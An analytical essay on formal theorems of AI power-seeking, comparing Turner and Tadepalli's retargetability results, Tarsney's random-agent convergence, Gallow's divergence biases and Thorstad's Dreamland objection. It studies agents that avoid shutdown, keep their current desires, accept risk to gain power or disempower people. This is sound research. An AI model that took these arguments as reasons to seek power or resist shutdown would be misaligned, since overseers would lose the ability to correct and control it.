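The table shows the probability that Pac-Man dies under each rule when the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0. Each column covers two of the six permutations, because swapping the utilities of the two fruits doesn't affect the chance of death. Turner and Tadepalli tabulate the first four rules, and the last two rows follow from the definitions of those rules.

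| Rule | Ghost has 10 | Ghost has 5 | Ghost has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimize | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Satisfice, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Best of 2 | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Quantilize, top half | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A permutation favours death when the probability of death is above 1/2. For every rule except satisficing, this happens in only one column, so four permutations favour survival and two favour death. The minimizer dies in a different column from the maximizer, but the counts are the same because minimizing a utility function is equivalent to maximizing its negative.

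Under satisficing, only the two permutations in the last column favour survival, and the other four are tied. With a threshold of 3, Pac-Man picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5, so if one of them is the ghost, he dies with probability exactly 1/2. Turner and Tadepalli write in their caption that two-thirds of the permutations favour survival under each rule they tabulate, but their own figures for satisficing give one-third. The theorem still holds, because it ignores ties and no permutation favours death, but the n/(n + 1) share holds here only if ties are included.

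The count also doesn't show how close some of the choices are. Under best of 2, a permutation that makes the ghost best counts for death, although Pac-Man survives with probability 4/9. At a Boltzmann temperature of 100, all six permutations count for survival because the probability of death is never above about 0.35, even though the agent chooses almost at random.

The result for quantilizing is the narrowest. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers. They start from a base distribution over options, and Proposition A.11 covers only uniform ones. If the base distribution gives the ghost 90% of the probability and the agent samples from the whole distribution, Pac-Man dies with probability 0.9 at every setting, much as under the stubborn procedure. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to base distributions that make every option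 in B at least as probable as any option in A. Neither the proof nor the conjecture covers a base distribution chosen to make the options in B rare.

### Why depending only on expected utility is enough

Theorem A.13 replaces the list with a general condition. It covers any rule, sensible or not, whose probability of choosing from a set depends only on the expected utilities of the options in that set and of all the available options. For example, an agent following a rule that picks the outcome with utility closest to 7 would choose the outcome worth 5 in the Pac-Man example, so it would die in the two permutations that give the ghost 5.

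The proof follows the two-room argument for optimal policies, but compares the probabilities of choosing from each set instead of the sets' best totals. Suppose the rule favours A over B under a utility function u, and one of the n relabellings turns A into B₁, a part of B. Applying that relabelling to u swaps the probabilities of A and B₁, because the rule depends only on expected utilities and the available options as a whole have the same collection of expected utilities as before. The rule is then more likely to choose from B₁ than from A, and so more likely to choose from B, which includes B₁, than from A.

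This establishes the first condition for retargetability, and the second holds because every permutation of a utility function is also a utility function. For the third, suppose two relabellings, producing copies B₁ and B₂, turned two functions that favour A into the same new function. After the first relabelling, B₁ has A's old probability, which was higher than B₂'s, and B₂ keeps its own. So B₁ is more likely than B₂ under the new function. By the same reasoning, the second relabelling makes B₂ more likely than B₁, a contradiction.

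The stubborn rule picks the ghost whatever its utility, so relabelling the utilities doesn't produce this exchange of probabilities. A rule can fail less obviously if it depends on labels only occasionally. For example, a maximizer that breaks ties in the ghost's favour behaves like any other maximizer for most utility functions. But if all three utilities are equal, the orbit has one member, and Pac-Man dies there. Definition 3.2 requires a majority in every orbit, so the rule doesn't satisfy it.

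The condition on the options matters as much as the one on the rule. Suppose Pac-Man can either die to the ghost with certainty or choose between two gambles, one giving the cherry with probability 70% and the apple with 30%, and the other reversing the odds. Survival offers more options than death, but neither gamble is a copy of a certain outcome. If the utilities 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to the ghost, cherry and apple in some order, an expected-utility maximizer chooses death whenever the ghost has 10 or 9, because the best gamble is then worth at most 7. This happens in four of the six permutations, so having more options does not guarantee that most permutations favour survival, even when the rule depends only on expected utility.

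These results make weaker assumptions about agents than some summaries suggest. Tarsney groups the paper with theorems that assume the agent maximizes, or was trained to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards. That describes the earlier theorems better than Theorem 3.6, which is stated without rewards, or Theorem A.13, which covers minimizers. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the theorem widens only the class of decision rules, and that "tends to" still ranges over orbits of objectives and does not describe any fixed agent. Thorstad expects his objections to Turner and colleagues to apply to many of the theorems that extend their work. His point that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them, is no weaker for settings.

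### Leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game in which the player avoids traps, opens doors and collects items. Points are rare, which made the game hard for learning algorithms. They ask whether an agent tends to leave the room it starts in. They also consider which button the agent presses first, but that involves permuting the rewards of actions, which is a different count from permuting the rewards of outcomes.

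The outcome here is what the screen shows at step 1,000. Turner and Tadepalli divide the screens that the player could reach by then into "leave" screens, which the player can see only after leaving the first room, and "stay" screens, which are all the rest. The reward function can give each screen any number. The decision procedure finds the reachable screen with the highest number, breaking ties at random, and follows a policy that produces it. The game is deterministic, so each reachable screen has a policy that is guaranteed to produce it.

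The size of the majority is the number of leave screens divided by the number of stay screens, rounded down. With 100 stay screens and 1,050 leave screens, the leave screens form ten batches of 100, with 50 left over. Swapping the rewards of the stay screens with those of any one batch moves the agent's choice out of the stay group. That gives ten permutations that don't interfere with each other, and a majority of ten to one.

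A player can also leave the room, come back and see a screen that it could have seen without leaving, so some of the choices counted as staying actually involve leaving. This error makes the conclusion safer, because the agent leaves at least as often as it picks a leave screen. Corollary C.6 uses this fact to extend the majority result from screens to actual behaviour.

The proofs hold whatever the ratio is, but Turner and Tadepalli do not calculate it. They argue that leave screens must be far more numerous because there are more combinations of score, inventory and room outside than inside. They describe the argument in the main text as semi-formal. They seem clearly right that the ratio is large, but its exact size depends on counting screens that differ only in the score display as separate outcomes.

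### Reward as weights on four items

Nobody writes a reward function with an unrelated number for every possible screen, and Turner and Tadepalli remark that such functions would look like random noise to a person. In a second version, the reward therefore depends only on the items the player holds at step 1,000. Each of the four kinds of item has a weight, and the reward is the sum of each kind's count times its weight. A setting is now a list of four weights, and a permutation reshuffles them, so an orbit has at most 24 members instead of an astronomical number.

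Inside the first room, the player can end with the key or with nothing. Outside, it can end with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing, among other combinations. Swapping the key's weight with any of the other three items' weights turns the inventory "one key" into one that requires leaving. With three such swaps, Proposition C.9 gives a majority of at least three to one for leaving, again for a procedure that finds the best possible result.

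If all four weights are negative, the best inventory is an empty one, which the player can have inside or outside the room. The proof relies on the agent choosing randomly between equally good screens, and most screens with an empty inventory are outside. An agent that left only if it gained something would stay in the room under all 24 permutations, since the weights would all still be negative. The majority for leaving in these orbits therefore comes from how the procedure breaks ties, since the agent has no use for the outside world.

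### Which training methods qualify

No one can run an exhaustive search over 1,000 steps of play, so it is more practical to ask about learning algorithms. Here the setting goes into the training process, which produces a policy, and p is the probability that the trained policy behaves in a given way. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish retargetability, a property of the training process, from power-seeking, a property of the trained policy.

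*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a proof for a simple learner that has 100 tries at five levers with fixed payoffs. On each try it usually pulls the lever it rates highest, but with a small probability ε it tries one of the others. After the last try, it chooses the lever with the best rating. Swapping one lever's payoff with that of any of the other four redirects the learner, so it is 4-fold retargetable away from that lever. The argument needs the learner to find the best lever with high probability. The paper's lower bound on that probability is 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, which is about 92% if ε is 0.1 but only 22% if ε is 0.01. So the proof works for a learner that explores enough. Exploration is also the main issue in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

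DQN, the deep Q-network that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, fails the condition there. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from published results and report no training runs of their own. Another 2015 paper, by Arun Nair and colleagues, reports a score of zero for plain DQN on the game, so it never picked up the first key. Without the key it cannot leave the room, and the other items are all outside. The weights matter only when the player acquires an item. Since DQN never does, its reward in training is always zero whatever the weights, and its behaviour afterwards is the same. Like the stubborn procedure, DQN stays in the room at every setting of the four weights.

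Next they imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms to the right of the first. It can also finish with a sword, alone or together with the key. Suppose the weights are positive and all different, and the trained policy stays in the first room. Then the key must have a higher weight than the sword, since otherwise the agent would have left to get the sword, which we assumed it can do. Swapping the two weights therefore makes the agent leave, so the algorithm is simply retargetable out of the room.

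This argument is semi-formal. A perfect maximizer would never stay in the room under positive weights, because a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone, so the exchange matters only for a learner that sometimes settles for less than the best. The argument assumes that such a learner will still reliably go for the sword once the sword has the higher weight. It also requires the weights to be positive and unequal. If all the weights are zero, training provides no signal, and Turner and Tadepalli expect the learner to stay where it started. Permuting four zeros changes nothing, so including this one setting in Θ would make retargetability impossible.

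Turner and Tadepalli's example of a capable method is Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021. It can discover distant parts of the game and record how to return to them. Turner and Tadepalli argue that it is "probably good at exploring" even when the only reward is for items held at the end, and so should collect different items when the weights change. They do not prove or test this.

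### The conjecture that better training is more retargetable

Generalizing from the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are often impressive because their users can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another. A useful training method should be able to teach many tasks. They give the example of a reward of 1 for the starting state of the game and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable method will train an agent that stays put. If the reward then moves to the end of the game, a strong method produces an agent that finishes the game, while a weak one still produces an agent that gets nowhere.

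They apply the same reasoning outside games. An agent that cannot learn long and complicated sequences of actions cannot keep itself running against its designers' wishes, whatever its reward function. Training becomes retargetable towards outcomes that require power only when the agent is competent enough to reach them. They speculate that sufficiently advanced training will then produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function. They also speculate that a highly capable agent may pursue goals represented inside it, and that different reward settings would instil different goals. The theorem does not address whether training works like this.

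Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a procedure approaches a retargetable one as it runs for longer, it will show the same majority after some finite time, under "rather mild conditions" that they do not state. This would cover methods that reach an optimal policy only in the limit.

More capable agents are plausibly more retargetable insofar as they explore better, since an agent that cannot reach an outcome cannot be steered to it. But a method can have the formal property without being capable. The random chooser has it, and so does a learner that always leaves the room regardless of the weights. A very capable method can also lack it. Suppose every item weight lies between 0 and 10, the player can carry only a few items, and the designers add a fixed penalty of 1,000 for leaving the first room. However well the agent explores, it would then stay in that room under every permutation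 of the weights, because the penalty is part of the training procedure and the permutations do not move it. If the designers treated the penalty as a fifth adjustable weight, some permutations would attach it to an item instead, and the agent could be better off leaving. Whether a training method counts as retargetable therefore depends partly on which of its inputs one treats as the parameter.

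## Probability distributions that treat all outcomes alike

People predicting what an unknown agent will do usually want probabilities, which orbit counts don't provide. Tarsney gets probabilities without settling on a single distribution of goals. He supposes that the agent's utility function is drawn at random, sets three conditions that express ignorance about which function is drawn, and looks for statements that hold under every distribution meeting them. For some choices no such statement exists, because two distributions that meet the conditions give opposite predictions.

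### Three conditions

The agent in this model moves through a decision tree, a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes, of which there must be at least three. A strategy is a plan for every choice the agent might face, and it may include randomizing. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes, so each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from. A utility function assigns each final outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. Unlike in an MDP, only the final outcome counts, so there is no discount rate.

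The distribution over utility functions must be symmetric, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how probable the utility function is. For example, utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the ghost, cherry and apple must be as probable as the same three numbers in any other order. This expresses the idea that we have no reason to expect the agent to favour one outcome over another. Drawing each outcome's utility independently from the same distribution satisfies this condition, but so do many distributions with correlated utilities. For instance, two of the three outcomes might always have utility 1 and the other 0, with each outcome equally likely to have the 0. The correlations must be the same for every pair of outcomes. If the cherry and the apple always have equal utility and the ghost's varies independently, the distribution is not symmetric.

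The distribution must also be regular, meaning that every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability, however small, because someone ignorant of the agent's goals cannot rule out any kind of goal in advance.

Finally, there must be zero probability that all outcomes have the same utility. This condition reflects the only thing we are supposed to know, that the agent has some goal. Tarsney argues that a system indifferent to every outcome has no final goals and doesn't seem to be an agent.

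### Degrees of convergence and the link to orbits

A "random agent" is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function comes from a distribution of this kind. It chooses at random between equally good options. Tarsney considers relations of "more power" between positions in a decision tree, and asks what a random agent does when it must choose between two positions that such a relation ranks. He defines three degrees of instrumental convergence:

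- **Weak:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other one.
- **Strict:** the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position.
- **Absolute:** the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

In each case the claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

Weak convergence is another form of the orbit relation. If survival is preferred at least as often as death in every orbit, it is at least as likely to be the better choice under any symmetric distribution, just as with independent rewards. This holds because the members of any one orbit are equally likely, even though some orbits may be far more likely than others. Likewise, if survival has a majority of n to one in every orbit, the agent is at least n times as likely to prefer survival as to prefer death.

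The reverse is also true. If more members of one orbit favour death, then a distribution that gives each member of that orbit the same probability, and gives no probability to any other utility function, is symmetric and makes death the more likely choice. This distribution is not regular, but mixing in a small enough share of independent uniform utilities makes it regular and still leaves death more likely. A statement about every orbit is therefore equivalent to one about every distribution that Tarsney allows.

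In the small Pac-Man example, the random agent survives with probability exactly 2/3 under all of these distributions. Survival outnumbers death two to one in each orbit, except when the ghost can tie with a fruit for the highest utility. If the utilities are 1, 1 and 0, the agent survives when the ghost has the 0 and otherwise chooses at random between the ghost and the tied fruit, so its probability of survival is still 2/3.

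### Four meanings of "more power"

For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence he states |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, and all lotteries close to those | Absolute |
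| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes of the other position | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes of the other position | Strict |

Proposition 1 covers the case where one set of available lotteries contains another. The larger set is never worse for the agent, which gives weak convergence. For strict convergence, take a lottery that only the larger set contains. Because the agent can randomize, the smaller set is convex, so a hyperplane separates it from the extra lottery. This hyperplane corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. All sufficiently similar utility functions do the same, and regularity gives them positive probability. For example, suppose Pac-Man can either commit to the cherry or keep the choice between cherry and apple, and he never values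 them equally. Half the time he prefers the apple and keeps the choice. The other half he prefers the cherry, which both options allow, so he tosses a coin. He therefore keeps the choice with probability 3/4.

Proposition 2 concerns interiority, which requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. The agent can therefore take the best lottery in the smaller set, move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and still be inside the larger set. Every agent gains from this except one that is indifferent between all outcomes, which the third condition excludes. For example, suppose one position gives each of three outcomes probability 1/3, and another lets the agent raise any one of them to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. If a is the highest utility and b and c are the others, the second position's expected utility is higher by (2/15) × (2a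 − b − c), which is positive unless all three utilities are equal.

Such an agent will also take risks to gain power. With utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, the first position is worth 0.5 and the second 0.7. The agent would accept up to a 2/7 risk of its worst outcome to try to move from the first position to the second.

Inclusion and interiority require the two positions to offer some of the same lotteries. Permuted inclusion drops this requirement, since someone who doesn't know the agent's goals should not care which outcomes it can bring about. By Proposition 3, permuted inclusion is weakly convergent. Suppose the relabelling swaps the ghost and the cherry. A symmetric distribution makes each utility function as likely as the one with those two utilities swapped, so the agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its mirror image as the reverse. Adding lotteries to the mirror image cannot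 make it less attractive.

But the added lotteries may make no difference, so the convergence isn't strict. In Tarsney's example, one position offers a single lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into the first of these, so the second position has more power. But the agent prefers the first position if it likes the first outcome better than the second, and the second position if it likes the second outcome better, so it is equally likely to prefer either position.

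For permuted interiority, Proposition 4 restores strict convergence. Any agent that isn't wholly indifferent strictly prefers the more powerful position to the mirror image of the weaker one. Since the agent is as likely to prefer the mirror image to the weaker position as the reverse, it prefers the more powerful position at least half the time. It also does so when it prefers the weaker position to its mirror image only narrowly. Some agents still prefer the weaker position. Suppose the weaker position gives the ghost probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4, and the more powerful one lets the agent choose among lotteries very close to the one that gives the cherry 1/2 and the others 1/4. An agent that wants only the ghost then takes the weaker position.

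Both permuted results need a restriction that Tarsney does not state. His definitions allow any relabelling, including one that cycles three outcomes. Consider lottery L, which gives the ghost, cherry and apple probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and lottery M, which gives them 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Moving every probability one place along turns L into M, so the two positions have equal power, and weak convergence would require the agent to choose each with probability 1/2. But suppose the utilities are 1, 0 and 0 in random order. The agent then prefers L only when the ghost has utility 1, so it prefers M with probability 2/3. Mixing in a small probability of uniformly distributed utilities to satisfy regularity barely changes this.

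Proposition 4 fails in the same way if the more powerful position offers L and only lotteries very close to it, while the other offers M. Both propositions hold if the relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs or leaves them unchanged. The proof for the two-room environment needed the same restriction.

Even with this repair, permuted interiority doesn't cover the small Pac-Man example. In the triangle of all lotteries over the ghost, cherry and apple, the lotteries available to a survivor form one edge, which has no interior. Permuted inclusion does apply, but it guarantees only that survival is at least as likely as death, although counting orbits gives 2/3 for survival. Tarsney notes that some relations weaker than permuted interiority are also strictly convergent. None of the four relations ranks a certain death against an uncertain survival, because certainty of one outcome is a corner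 of the triangle, and no relabelling of the outcomes can put a corner into a set that has none. The theorems about average reward have the same difficulty with random ghosts.

### Choices that ignorance cannot settle

Many pairs of positions are not ranked by any of these relations, so it would be useful to have a single measure of power that ranked every pair. By Proposition 5, no complete ranking can be weakly convergent and also strictly convergent wherever it places one position above another. The proof uses a choice between two positions that treat all outcomes alike. With three outcomes, they are:

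- **Option one:** the agent removes one outcome, and the other two have probability 1/2 each.
- **Option two:** the agent picks one outcome to have probability 3/5, and the other two have 1/5 each.

Let a, b and c be the utilities from highest to lowest. Option one removes the worst outcome and has expected utility (a + b)/2. Option two favours the best outcome and has expected utility (3a + b + c)/5. Option one is better when (b − c)/(a − c) is greater than 1/3, meaning that the middle utility is more than a third of the way from the lowest to the highest. With utilities 1, 0.9 and 0, option one is worth 0.95 and option two 0.78. If the middle utility is 0.1 instead, option one is worth 0.55 and option two 0.62.

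If the three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so the agent chooses option one with probability 2/3. If they are independent but log-uniform between 0.000001 and 1, a utility between 0.000001 and 0.00001 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. The highest utility is then usually far above the middle one, and the probability of option one falls to about 0.197. Log-uniform utilities are not regular, because they are never below one millionth. A mixture of 99% log-uniform and 1% uniform utilities meets all three conditions, and the probability of option one is then about 0.202.

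Counting within orbits also doesn't show that either option is better for "most" utility functions, because neither is favoured in every orbit. Rearranging the three utilities doesn't change which is the highest, middle or lowest, and both options let the agent choose which outcome to favour or remove, so the same option is better for every utility function in an orbit. Option one is better for every function in the orbit of 1, 0.9 and 0, and option two is better for every function in the orbit of 1, 0.1 and 0.

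Unlike in the small Pac-Man example, the scale of utilities matters here even if every outcome is rescaled in the same way. Applying the same increasing function to three uniform utilities can make them log-uniform, which lowers the probability of option one from 2/3 to about 1/5.

Tarsney explains the reversal by distinguishing two kinds of agent. An agent that is easy to please considers most outcomes nearly perfect and mainly wants the power to avoid a few bad ones, which option one provides. An agent that is hard to please sees little value in most outcomes and wants the power to make its few favourites more likely, so it prefers option two. Both are real kinds of power, and we can't infer from our ignorance of the agent's goals which one it will want.

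A numerical score for power can hide this problem. Tarsney considers a score that averages, over every event (set of outcomes), the highest probability the agent can give that event. Option one scores 0.6875 and option two scores 0.65. Anyone using this score to predict behaviour would expect agents to choose option one, but with log-uniform utilities about four in five choose option two.

Proposition 5 matters less when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For every expected-utility maximizer, no position is better than this. Suppose the alternative is an even chance of each of three outcomes, with utilities 1, x and 0. The agent would accept up to a (2 − x)/3 chance of its worst outcome if it would otherwise gain absolute power. This limit is two-thirds if the agent values only one outcome (x = 0) and one-third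 if it values two equally (x = 1). Complete certainty is unrealistic, but slightly less control lowers expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But if many agents hold one another in check, and seeking power involves sacrifice and risk, Tarsney expects the theorems to predict relatively little.

### Gallow's model

In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Gallow also samples an agent's desires at random, but under different conditions. Each of finitely many possible worlds has a number that measures how well it satisfies the desires of the agent, Sia. The numbers are drawn independently from distributions that are symmetric about the same average. For one of the results, the numbers must also all have the same normal distribution.

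Gallow's conditions and Tarsney's each allow some distributions that the other set excludes. Gallow's symmetry about the average excludes log-uniform utilities, which are mostly small with a few large ones. Gallow does allow Sia's feelings about one world to vary more than her feelings about another, which Tarsney's symmetry between outcomes rules out.

The difference is enough to settle the comparison between the two options above. Reflecting every utility about the average leaves a distribution of Gallow's kind unchanged, but a middle outcome a quarter of the way from worst to best moves to three-quarters of the way. The middle outcome is therefore as likely to be above one-third as below two-thirds. At least one of these is always true, so each has a probability of at least 1/2, and Sia is at least as likely to choose option one as option two. With normally distributed utilities, she chooses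 option one about 68% of the time. This result depends on the assumption that she is as likely to be easy to please as hard to please, which ignorance of her goals doesn't obviously justify.

The same reflection explains Gallow's Proposition 3, which he proves by other means. In a single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, whatever the acts are, because reflecting her desires reverses her preference between any two acts without changing the probabilities. But the result only compares complete courses of action two at a time, so most of the good ones could still start with the same step, such as acquiring a resource.

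When there are more than two acts, Gallow finds biases. He counts Sia as biased towards an act if she chooses it more often than she would by picking at random among the n acts, so an act can be "convergent" even if she probably won't choose it. He compares this to people asked to pick a number between one and a billion. They are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either.

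One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected utility is an average over its possible worlds, and averaging over many independent desires usually gives a result close to the middle. An act with only one possible result is more often very good or very bad, so it is more often the best of several. Suppose one act has only one possible result and each of two others spreads its probability evenly over four worlds. If desires are normally distributed and no world can follow from two different acts, Sia picks the first act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Gallow doubts that this bias favours the usual instrumental goals. For example, Sia cannot easily predict what she will do after improving her own intelligence, so self-improvement may leave more to chance.

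Another bias is towards keeping her current desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her current desires and choose between prizes a and b, or change her desires so that she will choose a. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If the numbers assigned to the worlds all have the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, even though she may care about whether her desires change.

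Finally, Sia is biased towards choices that lead to more choices. If she can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others tomorrow, and the values of all five have the same distribution, she waits with probability 4/5. The orbit count is also four to one in favour of waiting. But Gallow distinguishes this from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing opens up many more plans, so if her desires are normally distributed, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Tarsney's four relations do not rank the two choices, since every plan that starts with roulette carries some risk of death.

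### Is the connection between power and goals trivial?

Gallow objects that some definitions of power, such as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any downside, make it useful by definition. Free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will seek them by default. Gallow also separates the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. Even having more options can be a burden, since choosing takes effort and others may resent the person who has them.

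In reply, Tarsney concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are "formally fairly elementary" but denies that they are tautologies. His definitions, unlike the one Gallow criticizes, don't refer to the agent's own ends. He finds the results interesting because they show that agents may accept costs and risks to gain power, and because they cover several more specific goals. A dead agent has only one lottery, and a living one could probably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as much power. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Resources such as money or computing power may improve the agent's chances at almost anything, though Tarsney calls their link to power more tenuous.

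The argument about survival works only if "dead" and "alive but doing nothing" can lead to the same outcomes. Gallow rejects this kind of assumption for real decisions. He treats them as "grand world" decisions, where a description of the world includes what the agent chose. For example, if Sia wants to calculate digits of π, she may dislike being interrupted to seize resources, whatever she could do with them later. In a grand-world decision, no outcome can follow from two different acts. Neither act can offer any of the other's lotteries, so inclusion and interiority never apply. Permuted interiority never applies either, because each act gives zero probability to the other's outcomes, so its set of lotteries has no interior. Only permuted inclusion can apply, and it guarantees only weak convergence.

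Tarsney agrees that no goal could be absolutely convergent if agents can have preferences about their own actions, because an agent might dislike seeking power so much that it never would. But he suggests that weaker forms of convergence may still hold, because someone who doesn't know an agent's goals has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney do not claim to have shown that a random agent would disempower people. Gallow points out that other deliberating agents tend to present Sia with more decisions, so a future without humans might offer her fewer choices. Thorstad uses this to argue that showing option-preserving agents are common isn't enough to show that they would take power from humanity. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the order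 without having taken it from the others. He thinks power must be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves open when disempowering others is a convergent goal.

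## How the choice of states, actions or histories changes the count

Every definition of "most" so far assumes that the list of outcomes has already been chosen. Turner and Tadepalli allow an outcome to be a visit to a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of a physical item. As the small Pac-Man example showed, changing the list can change whether most reward functions favor survival or death.

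### Splitting and merging Pac-Man's outcomes

Suppose three ghosts stand next to Pac-Man, he can walk into any of them, and the game-over screen shows which one caught him. A model that keeps the three screens separate has five terminal states: three deaths, the cherry and the apple. If all five rewards are different, the orbit has 120 members, leaving out the start state's reward. The highest reward is on a death screen in 72 of them, a majority, and on a fruit in the other 48.

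Death also has the advantage under the formal definition, which covers every orbit. Swapping the cherry with one death screen and the apple with another turns both ways of surviving into ways of dying, so no orbit has more members that favour survival than members that favour death. If rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, death is best with probability 3/5. Tarsney's random agent also dies with probability 3/5 under every distribution that meets his conditions, because it is equally likely to choose each of the five outcomes.

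Copying the ghost's old reward onto all three screens shows where the reversal comes from. The six permutations of 10, 5 and 0 become six reward functions on five states. Pac-Man's best choice under each is unchanged, so four still favour survival and two favour death. But instead of forming one orbit, the six functions now fall in pairs into three orbits of 20 members each. If the ghost had 5 or 0, the new orbit has 12 members that favour death and 8 that favour survival. If the ghost had 10, it has 2 that favour death, none that favour survival and 18 ties. The added members are functions that don't give all three death screens the same reward.

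Merging outcomes also changes the count. The table compares four lists for the same game, assuming that no two rewards on a list are equal.

| Outcomes listed separately | Members favouring death | Members favouring survival |
|---|---|---|
| One ghost, cherry, apple | 2 | 4 |
| One ghost, one fruit | 1 | 1 |
| Three ghosts, cherry, apple | 72 | 48 |
| Three ghosts, one fruit | 18 | 6 |

Copies have this effect only if the agent can choose between them. Suppose Pac-Man can choose to die, but chance determines which of the three screens appears, each with equal probability. Death is then worth the average of the three screens' rewards. With independent uniform rewards, death is best with probability 5/18, or about 0.28, lower than the 1/3 for a single ghost. Neither death nor survival is best for a majority of every orbit. If one state has reward 1 and the others 0, death is best for three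 of the orbit's five reward functions and survival for the other two. If one state has reward 0 and the others 1, survival is best for three and ties with death for the other two.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses duplication to object to the theorems. His Dreamland Problem replaces the shutdown state in the two-room environment with Dreamland, a closed network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each of these states stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

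If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Three states are enough, provided the agent can also stay where it is. One corresponds to the right room's entrance and the others to R1 and R2. Proposition 6.9 then applies at every discount rate, so entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as entering the right room. The same holds for the left room.

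For average reward, the majority grows with the size of the network. The long-run patterns in the two rooms use the four states L1, L2, R1 and R2. A Dreamland of 400 states has space for 100 separate copies of them, so by Theorem D.11 at least 100 times as many reward functions in each orbit favour Dreamland as favour the rooms. When shutdown was a single state, the majority against it was at least three to one.

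Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. But then the danger is easy to remove, since designers could teach agents about Dreamland, and agents that would otherwise resist shutdown would go there instead. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would realise that Dreamland's states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the kind of argument that produced the original result. If replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states has little effect on behaviour, we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

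Turner had already accepted the equivalent of the first reply for Pac-Man in a 2021 essay, *MDPs are not subjective*. It discusses the suggestion that the red ghost might secretly be "5 googolplex different terminal states" (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Turner denies this, but agrees that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to have Pac-Man die immediately.

Accepting the same conclusion about Dreamland seems less damaging than Thorstad suggests, because the majority consists mostly of reward functions that distinguish between Dreamland's states, such as one that gives its highest reward for reaching the 212th sheep. If a designer gives every state in Dreamland a reward of 0 and some state in the rooms a positive reward, the agent has no reason to enter Dreamland, whether it has four states or 400. So teaching agents about Dreamland would not make them safe unless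 their goals concerned the details of what happens there. But this defence relies on an assumption about which reward functions designers are likely to write, which is not part of the theorem.

### Requiring the agent to value copies alike

One could make the second reply precise by excluding reward functions that treat copies differently. In the five-outcome Pac-Man game, the set Θ then contains only functions that give the three death screens the same reward. Consider a function that gives each screen 0, the cherry 10 and the apple 5. Swapping the cherry's reward with one screen's produces a function that favours death, but Θ now excludes it because its screens are worth 10, 0 and 0. This violates the second condition for n-fold retargetability, which requires every permuted setting to be an allowed one. No other permutation helps, because the three screens must have equal rewards and there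 is only one 10, so the majority for death disappears.

But excluding these functions does not restore the majority for survival. If each screen has reward 10 and the fruits have 5 and 0, the only other allowed member of the orbit swaps the fruits' rewards. Both members favour death, whereas most allowed members of the orbit in the previous paragraph favour survival, so neither option is better for "most" reward functions inside Θ.

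To recover the original result, we have to permute kinds of outcome instead of states. Each allowed function then assigns one number each to death, cherry and apple, so swapping death's number with the cherry's changes the reward of all three death screens at once. The count is again four to two for survival, however many death screens there are. Someone must also decide which states are of the same kind. A person who cares only whether Pac-Man eats would merge the two fruits, leaving an even split, while a person who cares which ghost wins would keep the death screens separate.

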